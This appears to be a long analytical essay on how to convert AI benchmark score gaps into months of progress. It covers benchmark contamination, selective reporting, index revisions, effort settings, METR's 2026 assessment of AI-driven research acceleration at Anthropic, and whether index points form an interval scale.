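The two software tests are the most useful pair because they cover roughly the same subject. Opus 4.6 leads by 5 percentage points on the public test and by 16 on the private one. Part of that difference arises because scores flatten near 100%, but in log-odds the private gap is still more than twice the public one (0.65 against 0.28).

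We would expect this if DeepSeek had trained V4 Pro towards SWE-bench Verified. But GPT-5.4 mini, a small closed model from OpenAI, scored 73% and 41% on the same two tests, close to V4 Pro's scores. Either OpenAI also trained its model towards SWE-bench Verified, or PortBench requires some ability that both models lack.

Analysts can correct the estimate by recalculating the months using private tests. CAISI did this in part by including two benchmarks that it describes as held-out and uncontaminated. But outsiders cannot check private test questions for mistakes or see which skills they favor.

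### Results that developers choose to publish

Developers choose which benchmark results to include when they announce a model. Choosing favorable results raises the new model's score, which increases the estimated months of progress over an older model and reduces a trailing developer's estimated lag. Warning signs include missing results on well-known benchmarks and a drop in the model's standing once outsiders test it on a wider set of benchmarks.

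CAISI committed to its benchmarks before it saw the results, to avoid choosing ones that favored a particular outcome. It also reproduced DeepSeek's reported score on GPQA Diamond, so badly chosen settings are unlikely to explain V4 Pro's weaker results on other benchmarks.

Epoch AI reduces the problem by running some benchmarks itself and collecting results from independent leaderboards, which publish good and bad results alike. It lists 14 benchmarks for which it relies on developers' reports. Nearly all are older tests, such as GSM8K (school mathematics) and HellaSwag (commonsense reasoning), so selective reporting probably affects old models more than new ones. If it inflated the old models' scores, the early frontier would look too high and later progress too small.

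An index score based mainly on the developer's own results is provisional, so the best correction for a new model is often to wait for independent results.

### Saturated tests

Saturation usually shortens the estimated lag in months, because a test that both models have nearly mastered adds almost nothing to the gap between them. In CAISI's results, GPT-5.5 averages 87% over nine benchmarks and V4 Pro averages 72%, a gap of 14 percentage points. Excluding the four benchmarks on which both models score at least 90% widens the gap to 24 points.

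Saturation matters most for an index that is a simple or weighted average, since the ECI's formula accounts for scores flattening near 100%. With either kind of index, a forecaster should exclude saturated tests when calculating both the trend and the gap.

Forecasters can estimate when a test will saturate. The blogger datamager considers a test saturated once top models should score above 90%, and in mid-2026 estimated when each test in the Artificial Analysis index would reach that point. GPQA Diamond already had, and Terminal-Bench 2.1, which consists of tasks that models perform by typing commands, was expected to by about October. Artificial Analysis replaced both in September. GPQA had lasted unusually long. On an Epoch AI podcast, Greg Burnham said it was created in late 2023 and saturated in the winter of 2025.

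Replacing easy tests with hard ones can introduce a different bias. Artificial Analysis warns that Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult expert questions, may be biased against the models its creators used to select the questions. Those models are older, so the bias would make later progress look too large.

### How one index changed in 2026

Artificial Analysis revised its Intelligence Index five times in 2026:

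| Version | Date | Main changes | Weight of private tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | January | Replaced three older tests, including AIME 2025 | Not stated |
| 4.1 | June | Newer versions of three tests of agents | 20% |
| 4.2 | 4 September | Dropped GPQA Diamond, added two tests of office work | 40% |
| 4.3 | By 9 September | Harder Terminal-Bench, new test of business workflows | 45% |
| 5 | 27 October | Harder tests of coding and science | 60% |

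Artificial Analysis (2026) says it made the September changes because GPQA Diamond was saturated and because more private material would make the index harder for AI companies to game.

Each revision lowered or reordered scores without any change in the models. The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark* reports that the top score fell from 73 to 50 in January. In July, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol a score of 59. On the September version, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 47 and its successor, GPT-6 Astra, scored 53. The newer model was therefore 6 points ahead, but comparing its September score with GPT-5.6 Sol's July score would put it 6 points behind.

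Using a single version prevents that mistake, but the choice of version still affects the gap. GPT-6 Astra led its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, by 4 points on version 4.2 and 6 points on version 4.3, which came out within five days. If the slope had stayed the same, GPT-6 Astra's estimated progress in months would have grown by half. Claude Fable 5.1 led GPT-6 Astra on version 4.2, but Artificial Analysis scored both at 53 on version 4.3.

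Much of this came from changes in which skills counted toward the index. On the new Terminal-Bench, GPT-6 Astra scored 59.1% and Fable 5.1 scored 52.0%. The benchmark has a weight of 10%, so that difference is worth 0.7 index points. Fable 5.1 was still stronger on AA-Briefcase, a private test in which models work on simulated business projects, so private material did not simply favor one company.

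The index's weights had also changed. In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave GDPval-AA, a test of tasks from many occupations, a 20% weight in the index, and Claude Fable 5 led that test by a wide margin. By version 4.3, the test's weight was 10%. Halving the weight of a test on which Claude models do well lowers their index scores relative to those of other models, whether or not anyone has gamed the benchmarks.

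To measure progress across revisions, a forecaster needs a scale that links them. datamager built one from four eras of Artificial Analysis results, using models already on the scale to estimate the difficulty of each new test and never changing a model's published score. On this scale, OpenAI's o1 scores 1200, Kimi K3 scores 1846 and GPT-5.6 Sol scores 1900. datamager gives two recent rates for the frontier, 519 and 302 points a year, so the 54-point gap between Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6 Sol equals 1.2 or 2.1 months of progress. Freezing old scores keeps the record stable, but datamager then can't use later evidence to correct an early mistake.

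Artificial Analysis introduced its own linked scale, the Progress Index, alongside version 5 of its Intelligence Index. Artificial Analysis says the new scale stays consistent over time so that people can compare models released years apart. That makes it a better basis for converting score gaps into months than the Intelligence Index, whose versions measure different things.

### Why version 5 widened the open-closed gap

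The strongest open model was 3 points behind the leader on version 4.3 of the Artificial Analysis index and 12 points behind on version 5, according to *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* (2026), from the Chinese technology news site IT之家. On version 5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 46. Moonshot had promised to release Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights but had not yet done so. The best models already available to download scored 32, so counting only those would make the gap 26 points.

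A gap four times as large in points isn't necessarily four times as long in months, because version 5 also spread scores further apart. The difference between Claude Sonnet 5.5's scores at its lowest and highest effort settings grew from 20 points to 29, and GPT-6.1 Sol's grew from 10 to 20. If the whole scale had stretched in the same proportions, a 3-point gap would have become 4 to 6 points, so stretching seems to explain only part of the increase.

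IT之家 argues that developers had inflated their scores by optimizing for public questions, and that the private tests removed this inflation. If so, the larger gap is closer to the truth, and earlier estimates of the lag between open and closed models were too short.

The individual results don't fit that explanation very well. IT之家 singles out two tests on which Kimi K3.1 Pro was especially far behind the best models, HLE-Diamond and Terminal-Bench-Science, and neither is private. HLE-Diamond, a selection of questions from Humanity's Last Exam, has a weight of 10%. Opus 5.5 scored 68% on it and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 37%, which accounts for about 3 of the 12 points. But open models did fairly well on FrontierCode 2.0, a coding benchmark with private material, where DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 28% and Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 25.7%.

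The new tests probably also favor other skills, such as scientific work and expert knowledge, in which open models are further behind. Both explanations may be partly right. Separating them would require public and private tests with the same subject, format and difficulty, and version 5 replaced too much at once to provide that comparison.

### The mix of subjects

Even with no gaming at all, an index favors developers whose strengths match its subjects. Artificial Analysis also publishes scores by professional field, which in early November showed very different gaps between the same two models:

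| Field | Claude Opus 5.5 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy and operations | 61 | 58 | 3 |
| Finance and accounting | 59 | 53 | 6 |
| Medicine | 58 | 52 | 6 |
| Law | 58 | 49 | 9 |
| Economics | 62 | 51 | 11 |
| Engineering | 65 | 50 | 15 |

An index weighted towards engineering would therefore make Kimi K3.1 Pro look much further behind than one weighted towards business strategy.

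Epoch AI publishes separate versions of the ECI for mathematics and software engineering, calculated from subsets of the general index's benchmarks and placed on the same scale. If a model scores 160 on the mathematics version and 155 on the general one, its mathematics results are what we would expect from a model with a general score of 160. At the general slope, those 5 points equal about four months of progress. A forecast about mathematics alone should also use a slope calculated from the mathematics scores, because progress may be faster or slower there. Epoch AI calculates a subject score only if the model scores between 5% and 95% on at least two of the subject's benchmarks.

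Claude models do better in software engineering than their general scores suggest, and worse in mathematics, according to Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026). The advantage in software has lasted through most generations, but the weakness in mathematics may be shrinking, since the mathematics scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 were both within a point of their general scores. An index with a lot of coding therefore adds months to Claude's lead over a rival, and one with a lot of mathematics shortens it.

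The mix of subjects can change a trend as well as a single gap. In June, Dborin (2026), a founder of the AI vendor Doubleword, calculated how long open models took to match closed ones on the Artificial Analysis index in *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*. The lag had been shrinking since the summer of 2024, and a straight line through it reached zero around 3 December 2026.

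Dborin then repeated the calculation for 18 Artificial Analysis measures and averaged the results. The average lag was almost flat, at just under five months throughout the period. Coding explains much of the difference. The lag on the coding index fell from 15 months to one or two, while the lag on most other measures rose moderately.

The average is also biased, because some results count more than once. Four of the 18 measures are themselves indexes built from several tests, and others are older and newer versions of the same test. Still, the average shows why extending the line to zero was unsafe. The forecast assumed that open models would keep catching up rapidly in coding and that this would make up for slower progress elsewhere. In late October, open models still trailed on both version 4.3 and version 5.

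### Effort at test time

Many models have an effort setting that controls how much computation they use on an answer. On version 5, Claude Opus 5.5 scores 58 at its highest setting, at an average cost of $10.04 per task, and 35 at its lowest, at $0.98 per task. The lower score is one point below that of Claude Haiku 5.5, a much smaller model. The 23-point range is almost twice the gap between Opus 5.5 and Kimi K3.1 Pro.

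Testing a new model at its highest setting and an older one at an ordinary setting overstates the months of progress between them, because some of the gap comes from using more compute per answer. Testing the trailing model at a lower setting than the leader likewise overstates its lag. Forecasters should check which setting each score comes from, especially when an index lists several versions of a model.

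Using the highest setting for both models is a fair way to compare the most they can do, but their costs may differ. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that both models scored 53 on version 4.3, with GPT-6 Astra costing $3.26 per task and Claude Fable 5.1 costing $7.63. GPT-6 Astra also produced about a third as much text, at 27,000 tokens (words or parts of words) per task against 78,000. With a limit of $3.26 per task, Fable 5.1 would have to run at a lower effort setting and would probably score lower, which would turn the gap of zero months into a lead for GPT-6 Astra.

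The names of the settings can also be misleading. On GDPval-AA, GPT-6 Astra took 24 turns per task at its highest setting, compared with 45 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 60 for Fable 5.1. Astra scored about 45 points below GPT-5.6 Sol on the test's own scale. It may have stopped too early on some tasks, in which case its score understates what it could do if encouraged to keep working.

CAISI gave every model the same token budget on its agent tests, with a million weighted tokens for PortBench and half a million for SWE-bench Verified. This prevents one model from outscoring the others by using far more computation, but a tight limit also penalizes models that would improve with more tokens. CAISI notes that its SWE-bench Verified scores tend to be lower than other testers', probably in part because of the budget.

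On very long tasks, there may be no token budget that is clearly large enough. Tom Adamczewski, who developed the programming benchmark MirrorCode at Epoch AI, said on the podcast that the best systems had not completed the benchmark's hardest tasks with up to about a billion tokens. He did not know whether more tokens would be enough.

Kimi K3 is an open model that anyone can download for free, but most people don't have the equipment to run it. In September, Tom's Hardware reported from Mozilla's figures that the best open model able to run on one server was 10 points behind the top of the Artificial Analysis index, and the best for a single graphics processor was 23 points behind. A lag based on Kimi K3 would therefore be too short for the models an ordinary user can run at home.

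### A procedure for correcting the months

No single correction removes all these biases, so a forecaster should repeat the calculation in several ways:

1. Take all scores from one version of the index, and fit the reference trend to that version.
2. Recalculate the gap and the slope using private tests, or tests too new for developers to have trained towards them. If there are too few for a trend, compare public and private tests in the same subject.
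3. Leave out one benchmark at a time and recalculate both the gap and the slope.
4. Compare the models at their highest effort settings, then again at equal cost or with equal token budgets.
5. If the forecast concerns one subject, use an index and a slope for that subject.
6. Report the range of results and the choice behind each end of it.

For step 3, Epoch AI has an online tool that lets users design their own version of the ECI. On a weighted average, the new gap is easy to calculate by hand:

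gap without a test = (gap − weight × difference on that test) ÷ (1 − weight)

The table applies this to GPT-6 Astra's 6-point lead over GPT-5.6 Sol on version 4.3:

| Part left out | Weight | GPT-6 Astra's lead on it | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | | | 6.0 |
| GDP.pdf (questions about long documents) | 10% | 4 points | 6.2 |
| AutomationBench-AA (business workflows) | 5% | 9 points | 5.8 |
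| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 10% | 19 points | 4.5 |
| AA-Omniscience, avoiding false answers | 5% | 41 points | 4.2 |

Leaving out both of the last two parts reduces the gap to 2.4 points. Together they have only 15% of the weight, but they produce about two-thirds of the lead. This doesn't make the lead false, since giving fewer false answers is a real improvement. But a forecaster who describes it as several months of general progress should add that most of it came from two kinds of task. (The index scores are rounded, so the original gap could be anywhere from 5 to 7 points.)

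The final range can be wide, as it is for DeepSeek's V4 Pro. Its lag was about two months on the benchmarks DeepSeek published and 2.2 months on the Artificial Analysis index, as yaroslavvb calculated, but about eight months on CAISI's tests and 8.5 months on the ECI. Training towards public tests can't fully explain the difference, because the ECI includes many public benchmarks and still gives a similar lag to CAISI's tests. A fair summary is a lag of two to nine months, probably near the upper end, because both longer estimates come from independent testing and use methods that account for differences in difficulty between tests.

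## Telling a one-time jump from a faster pace

When a model scores well above the reference trend, a forecaster has to judge whether the score reflects a one-time jump or a faster pace. After a one-time jump, scores go back to rising at the old rate, and every later milestone arrives early by the same number of months. If the pace has increased, distant milestones move forward by more months than near ones.

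Suppose the frontier is at 162 and a forecaster expects some milestone at a hypothetical score of 175. At 1.18 points a month, the remaining 13 points take 11 months. For this target and two more distant ones, the table compares the wait at that rate with the wait after a single jump of 5.8 points and the wait at twice the monthly rate. The 5.8 points are Claude Mythos Preview's distance above Anthropic's own trend on the AECI.

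| Target score | Months at the old pace | Months after a 5.8-point jump | Months at twice the pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 175 | 11.0 | 6.1 | 5.5 |
| 188 | 22.0 | 17.1 | 11.0 |
| 201 | 33.1 | 28.1 | 16.5 |

The jump shortens the wait for each target by about five months, while doubling the slope halves it. The two forecasts differ by less than three weeks for the nearest target and by almost a year for the furthest.

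New scores can take a long time to show which forecast is right. A doubled slope adds an extra 1.18 points a month, so it needs about five months to raise the frontier as much as the jump did at once. After about nine months, the frontier would be 5 points higher than the jump alone would have put it, which is half the width of Epoch AI's 90% band for a new record in January 2027. Scores from several new models can distinguish the two forecasts sooner than a score from one model can.

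### Which month is the unit

After a change of pace, "a month of progress" can mean a month at the old pace or a month at the new one. If the slope doubles from 1.18 to 2.36 points a month, a 13-point gap equals 11 months at the old pace and 5.5 months at the new one.

In *dprkay's Shortform*, the LessWrong user dprkay (2026) compared two unreleased Anthropic models with public ones that had the same dates on a chart of AECI scores. The unreleased models were 1.6 to 1.7 points ahead, which dprkay converts to three weeks of progress at the recent rate of 29 points a year. At the rate before October 2025, about 15 points a year, the same lead is more than five weeks.

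Acceleration should be measured against the old pace, because a line fitted only to the past year's scores would always show about one year of progress for that year, however fast it was. The new pace is more useful for forecasts if it lasts. Either way, the forecaster should name the period that sets the rate, as in "24 months of progress at the pace of March 2024 to October 2025."

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

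The best evidence of a lasting change comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, doing about as much work as two and a half full-time people. They interviewed about 15 employees and took no payment except free use of Anthropic's models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic gave METR training metrics, staff surveys, and benchmark scores for unreleased models, but METR did not test those models itself.

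METR's main estimate of the slope ratio on the AECI was 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), but other reasonable choices of data and method gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. A ratio of 1.1 would mean hardly any acceleration, and the confidence interval doesn't include the uncertainty from these choices.

Based on more than the index, METR concluded overall that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as from March 2024 to October 2025. It added that a ratio of 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising.

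Outsiders can check only part of METR's reasoning because Anthropic, which had the right to redact anything that was not public, removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said in a statement printed by ETV Bharat that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to speed up. According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI), the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris points out that the AECI scores were not METR's main reason for its conclusion. A flaw in the AECI estimate would therefore weaken METR's judgement without refuting it.

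### What the unreleased models added

Anthropic had given a lower ratio, 1.7, in the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5. According to the news site Infobae, METR's figure is higher because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released. The Indian Express reports that three of these, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, finished training between July and October 2026.

Scores at the end of a line strongly affect its slope, but the difference between ratios of 1.7 and 1.9 is small. With an earlier rate of about 15 points a year, the two ratios differ by only 3 points after a year, which is about the margin of error on Claude Fable 5's public score alone. The higher ratio is therefore weak evidence that the pace rose again during 2026.

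The unreleased models are more useful than the public ones for testing whether Mythos Preview was only a one-time jump. If it was, later models should lie on a line parallel to the old trend line but several points higher. thezvi thinks the public models alone could fit that pattern, but that the unreleased ones rule it out because their scores keep climbing too steeply.

A jump and a faster pace can also occur together. dprkay redrew METR's chart with both and got a slope after Mythos Preview 1.63 times the earlier one. The philosopher Toby Ord, whose argument Rodriguez summarizes, allows for a one-time gain from the much larger training run behind Mythos and gets a ratio of about 1.4.

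| Estimate | Slope ratio | Months of progress per year, at the old pace |
|---|---|---|
| METR, including unreleased models | 1.9 | 23 |
| Haiku 5.5 system card | 1.7 | 20 |
| dprkay, with a jump at Mythos Preview | 1.63 | 20 |
| dprkay, with the slope changing ten weeks after the jump | 1.69 | 20 |
| Ord, allowing for a jump | about 1.4 | 17 |

(For dprkay's and Ord's estimates, the last column leaves out the jump itself.)

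All five are accelerations, but they would shorten the wait by different amounts. The 22-month wait for a score of 188 would fall to less than 12 months at a ratio of 1.9, and to almost 16 at 1.4. dprkay's fits use METR's published chart, whose error bars are large, so the difference between 1.63 and 1.69 means very little.

Whether to allow for a jump depends on why Mythos Preview was so strong. *Over eight months of progress in two* suggested that its training compute might have been above Anthropic's trend, in which case the pace could fall back. METR's confidence that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration counts against this explanation, but dprkay notes that METR may be referring only to the change in slope. dprkay also argues that if Mythos Preview's compute was on trend, the much weaker Claude Opus 4.7 must have received less compute than the trend predicts.

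The choice of model family can also mislead. dprkay's line through recent Opus models rises by 34.8 points a year, compared with 27 to 29 for the Mythos line. The two rates can't both last, because the smaller Opus models would soon overtake the larger Mythos models. Anthropic may have trained the newer Opus models partly on Mythos outputs, which would let them catch up quickly for a while.

### Catching up with rivals

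A company can also speed up because it started behind. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* responds to METR's report by comparing individual companies' public scores. OpenAI's pace roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's roughly doubled in late 2025. The frontier sped up only once, because OpenAI led it after the first change and Anthropic shared the lead after the second. nostalgebraist asks whether Anthropic simply got the same benefit from reasoning training a year later.

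That explanation has to account for the delay, since Anthropic released a reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025. Anthropic may have expanded its reasoning training only later.

Epoch AI's September data show how much catching up could contribute to a company's pace. Claude Opus 4.5 was 4.3 points below the trend line for all companies in November 2025, and Fable 5 was half a point above it in June 2026. Anthropic's best score rose by 12.5 points in those 6.5 months, a rate of 23 points a year, 1.6 times the slope of the line. The line rose by 7.7 points in that time, and the other 4.8 points came from Anthropic moving from below the line to just above it, which it can't easily repeat.

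METR's estimate drops to 1.4 when it includes models from all developers. Bot Mutiny gives two possible explanations for the difference. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its progress, making its later pace look too fast, so 1.4 would be closer to the truth. Or other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks, which would make Anthropic's record the better guide.

The public frontier shows no clear sign of a second acceleration. If it had risen at twice the trend rate after Fable 5's release, the best model in late October would have scored about 173. The highest score on Epoch AI's list was 169, and revisions to the index had probably raised that figure. This is good evidence that the public frontier's pace has not doubled since June, but it is little evidence about models that companies have kept for internal use.

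Rodriguez reports that the economist Karthik Tadepalli checked METR's result against public scores, expecting to cast doubt on it, but ended up convinced.

An unusually slow base period would also raise the ratio. A pace of 29 points a year is 1.9 times a base of 15, but only 1.6 times a base of 18. METR lists this among the reasons its estimate may be too high. Another reason is that the AECI consists mainly of tasks whose answers are easy to verify, and training may have improved models fastest on such tasks.

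### How much of the acceleration came from AI

METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the current increase in the pace of progress, not 80% of all progress. If the pace has doubled and the contributions add up, AI adds 0.8 times the old pace, and without it Anthropic would be progressing at 1.2 times the old pace.

The guess is very uncertain. METR had no decisive evidence about AI's role, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about it, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). One researcher's preferred explanation was a factor other than AI, but Anthropic redacted what it was.

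Rodriguez points out that the acceleration began at about the time Claude became able to write code on its own for hours. But a new model should take months to affect the scores of its successors, because researchers have to learn to use it and then train the next model. dprkay therefore thinks that if AI caused the change of slope, it was more likely Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, than Mythos Preview. Even Opus 4.5 came out a month after METR's starting date, which fits METR's view that other causes probably played a large role in late 2025.

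Measures of individual productivity are hard to convert into progress. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic reports that its engineers each contributed eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as before, but says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. In informal polls, employees estimated that the latest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR treated the polls as very weak evidence.

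A large rise in productivity is needed to double progress, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but did not work on the assessment. Her argument can be followed with the example in Anthropic's safety policy, where a normal year brings three times the computing power and three times the algorithmic efficiency:

1. Doubling the pace means multiplying the effective scale of training by 81 in a year instead of 9.
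2. If computing power still only triples, algorithmic efficiency has to rise 27-fold. That is three normal years of algorithmic progress, since 3 × 3 × 3 = 27. Cotra's own range is two to three times the normal rate.
3. Researchers also need computing power for experiments. If labor and experiments matter equally, the rate of algorithmic progress grows with the square root of labor, so tripling it takes nine times the labor. Cotra's range is four to nine times.

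Cotra raises the estimate to about ten times because researchers find the easy improvements first, and faster progress uses them up sooner. This is close to the 12-fold gain that employees reported, but those polls are weak evidence, so the match adds little support.

The same argument suggests that progress could also speed up temporarily, which falls between a one-time jump and a lasting change of pace. If AI made researchers ten times as productive and then raised their productivity no further, progress would speed up at first but slow again as new ideas became harder to find. In Cotra's model, the contribution from AI has to keep growing to maintain the doubled pace.

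Faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration, according to an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano that Naam reports in *The Real World vs the Graphs*. The analysis does not establish how much of the gain came from AI.

Their finding doesn't necessarily contradict METR's, because METR ruled out only faster growth in training compute. Companies also spend money on staff, data and experiments. dprkay notes that two of the 11 researchers METR quoted mentioned hiring, and one of them called it the biggest factor. Spending and AI assistance also overlap, because companies pay for the computing power their AI assistants use. By mid-August, the researcher at the 90th percentile at OpenAI was using about $7,500 worth of AI output a day, according to dprkay's reading of a company chart.

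### Release dates and internal dates

A slope also depends on which date the forecaster uses for each model. After training a model, a company gives it to staff and may release it weeks or months later, or never. The date staff get the model is better for studying AI's effect on research, because they can then start using it to help build its successor.

If every model is released two months after it is finished, using release dates instead of completion dates moves the whole line two months later but leaves its slope unchanged. Problems arise when the delay changes or when a forecaster mixes the two kinds of date.

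Suppose a company's internal models improve by a steady 15 points a year, and it releases each one two months after staff get it. A forecaster dates the first model by its release, but dates the last model by when staff got it, because it has not yet been released. Staff got the two models 12 months apart, so their scores differ by 15 points, but the forecaster's dates are only ten months apart. The forecaster therefore calculates a rate of 18 points a year and an apparent slope ratio of 1.2, although the pace never changed.

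A growing delay has the opposite effect. If the company releases the first model after one month and the last after four, the same 15 points span 15 months of release dates, so the apparent rate is 12 points a year, a slowdown of 20%. If companies hold back their strongest models for longer, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, the public frontier can look steady while internal progress speeds up.

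Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that an unreleased model can be placed on the same timeline as public ones by the date it became available to most Anthropic employees. This avoids distorting the timeline only if the released models are dated the same way. Outsiders rarely know the internal dates for other companies' models, so a comparison between companies usually has to use release dates and leave out unreleased models.

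### Safety thresholds stated as rates

Whether a change is a jump or a faster pace affects whether a company has crossed a safety threshold. The version of Anthropic's policy in force since July 2026 refers to "dramatic" acceleration. To cross the threshold, the company has to double its fastest earlier rate, so an unusually slow base period is less of a problem.

A one-time jump raises the ratio less when the measurement period is longer. A jump worth 5.1 months, like Mythos Preview's on the AECI, gives a ratio of 1.85 over six months but only 1.4 over a year. A longer period reduces false alarms but delays detection of a real change. If the pace doubled halfway through a year, the ratio for the whole year would be only 1.5.

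Anthropic's statements in 2026 show how much can depend on a small difference. In July, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 5 did not cross the threshold. In August, its public risk report said that AI was speeding up research, "but not yet by a factor of 2." According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still considered a factor above 2 plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. The difference between 1.97 and 2 would be about half a point on the AECI over a year, which is far too small to measure.

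By early November, Anthropic was telling investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and days later it declared that it had. Cotra had already concluded from METR's report that the company had crossed it.

OpenAI set a much higher threshold in the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework: five times the pace of 2024. The company would have to sustain that pace for several months, which should exclude a single jump. But the 2024 baseline is ambiguous, because reasoning models arrived in September and changed the pace. Five times the non-reasoning slope of 6.4 points a year is 32 points a year on the public ECI, while five times the reasoning slope of 14.2 is 71. The step from o1 to o3, OpenAI's example of a generational improvement, would have to take about seven weeks at the lower rate and about three at the higher one.

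## Whether equal gaps on an index mean equal progress

Dividing a gap by a slope assumes that every index point represents the same amount of progress, and so does any claim that the pace has doubled. If points near the top of the scale represent more or less progress than points lower down, a slope measured in 2024 can give the wrong number of months for a gap in 2026, and a bend in the trend line might come from the scale rather than from a change in the pace of progress.

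### Order and equal steps

An ordinal scale, such as finishing places in a race, shows the order but not the size of the gaps. On an interval scale, such as degrees Celsius, equal differences in the numbers stand for equal differences in the thing measured.

The difference matters because a scale can be stretched in one region without changing any ranking. Suppose three models lead a hypothetical index in turn, and a second version of the index counts every point above 112 as two:

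| Model | Release | Original score | Stretched score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | January 2024 | 100 | 100 |
| B | January 2025 | 112 | 112 |
| C | January 2026 | 120 | 128 |

Progress at the frontier appears to slow down on the original scale, with a rise of 12 points in the first year and 8 in the second, but to speed up on the stretched scale, where the rises are 12 and 16. Dividing the gap between B and C by the average slope over the two years gives 9.6 months of progress on the original scale and 13.7 on the stretched one.

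A lag found by matching dates is the same on both scales, because date matching depends only on which of two scores is higher. If a rival releases Model D in July 2026 with a score of 111, B was the first model to score at least that high, so the lag is 18 months. But some refinements require equal units, such as interpolating between two records or treating scores within one point as equal.

Dividing a gap by a slope is also fairly safe if the frontier rose in a straight line across the gap's whole range, because the result is then the time the trend took to cross that range. For example, the reference trend took 6.3 months to rise from Claude Opus 4.6's score to Claude Fable 5's. Stretching the scale might turn the line into a curve, but the curve would still reach the two models' scores on the same dates.

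Unequal units become a problem when a forecaster applies the slope to a different part of the scale from the one used to estimate it, such as the range around GPT-4 or scores that no model has reached. The problem is greatest for slope ratios, because they compare rates in two different parts of the scale. Claims of acceleration therefore depend much more on equal units than estimates of the months between two recent models do.

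### The argument that no index has equal units

Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no existing measure of AI capability is an interval scale. To reflect capability, a score has to measure skill at the test accurately, and that skill has to correspond to the ability people care about. Both steps usually preserve the order of scores but can distort the gaps between them. Someone who gets 6 out of 10 on a math test is probably better at math than someone who gets 4, but few people would say 50% better.

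The choice of tasks in a single benchmark can distort how much progress its scores show. If 40 of the 100 problems in a math benchmark need the same technique, a model that learns the technique may gain 40 percentage points at once, which would overstate its progress in mathematics. An index built from many benchmarks averages out some of these distortions, but not the ones that the benchmarks share.

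Another source of distortion is the S-shaped curve the ECI uses to turn benchmark scores into capability. On that curve, going from 50% to 88% on a benchmark takes twice as much capability as going from 27% to 50%. If scores instead rose in a straight line with capability between 0% and 100%, it would take only 1.65 times as much. There is little reason in the data to prefer either shape, since Lewis points to a test by Ho and colleagues in which a straight line, cut off at 0% and 100%, fitted the scores about as well as the curve.

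Lewis considers this problem minor because it would change only the fine detail. Even replacing every ECI score with the model's rank gives numbers that correlate at about 0.97 with the original scores. But forecasters often want to convert gaps of a few points between neighboring models, and gaps that small are fine detail.

Lewis's larger objection is that benchmarks change along with the models, because researchers write new ones to separate current models. Suppose AI progress slowed, but each new benchmark separated models over a narrower range of ability than the last. Small gains in ability would then produce large gains in score, and the index might keep rising in a straight line. The statistical method can detect this only by assuming that the curve relating score to ability has the same shape for every benchmark, apart from its position and steepness. Without that assumption, the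 scores can only rank the models.

Epoch AI's data show some sign of such a change. Lewis found that benchmarks released since the start of 2024 have slopes about 1.5 times as steep, on average, as earlier ones. Many of the new benchmarks test mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which suit reasoning models. The acceleration that Epoch AI found in 2024 could therefore be partly due to the newer benchmarks.

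Lewis suspects that the same flaw affects METR's time horizons, whose growth also sped up in 2024 and so seems to confirm the acceleration. METR combines a set of very short tasks with a set of longer ones, and progress appears to speed up near the point where the two sets meet, when models complete about a quarter of all the tasks.

Lewis calls this evidence far from conclusive. The newer benchmarks may be better at separating models, and the method would then correctly account for their steeper slopes. Older benchmarks may also seem to have shallow slopes because most of the tested models are recent and score near the maximum on them. If Lewis is right, the ratio of 2.2 between the reasoning and non-reasoning slopes is probably too high. The estimated number of months between Opus 4.6 and Fable 5 would change much less, because both models came out long after the change in benchmarks.

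### The argument for treating points as equal

Epoch AI's *FAQ* describes the ECI scale as linear. Under the index formula, this means that equal gains in ECI points multiply a model's odds of success on any one benchmark by the same factor. With a slope of 0.1, a gain of 10 points multiplies the odds by 2.7 wherever the model starts. A model that scores 50% should rise to 73% after gaining 10 points, and to 88% after another 10.

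But the factor differs between benchmarks. With a slope of 0.2, the same 10 points multiply the odds by 7.4. Lewis accepts that a set of benchmarks with identical slopes could in principle produce a real interval scale. Equal steps on that scale would mean equal gains in the log-odds of a correct answer, which is not the same as equal gains in ability.

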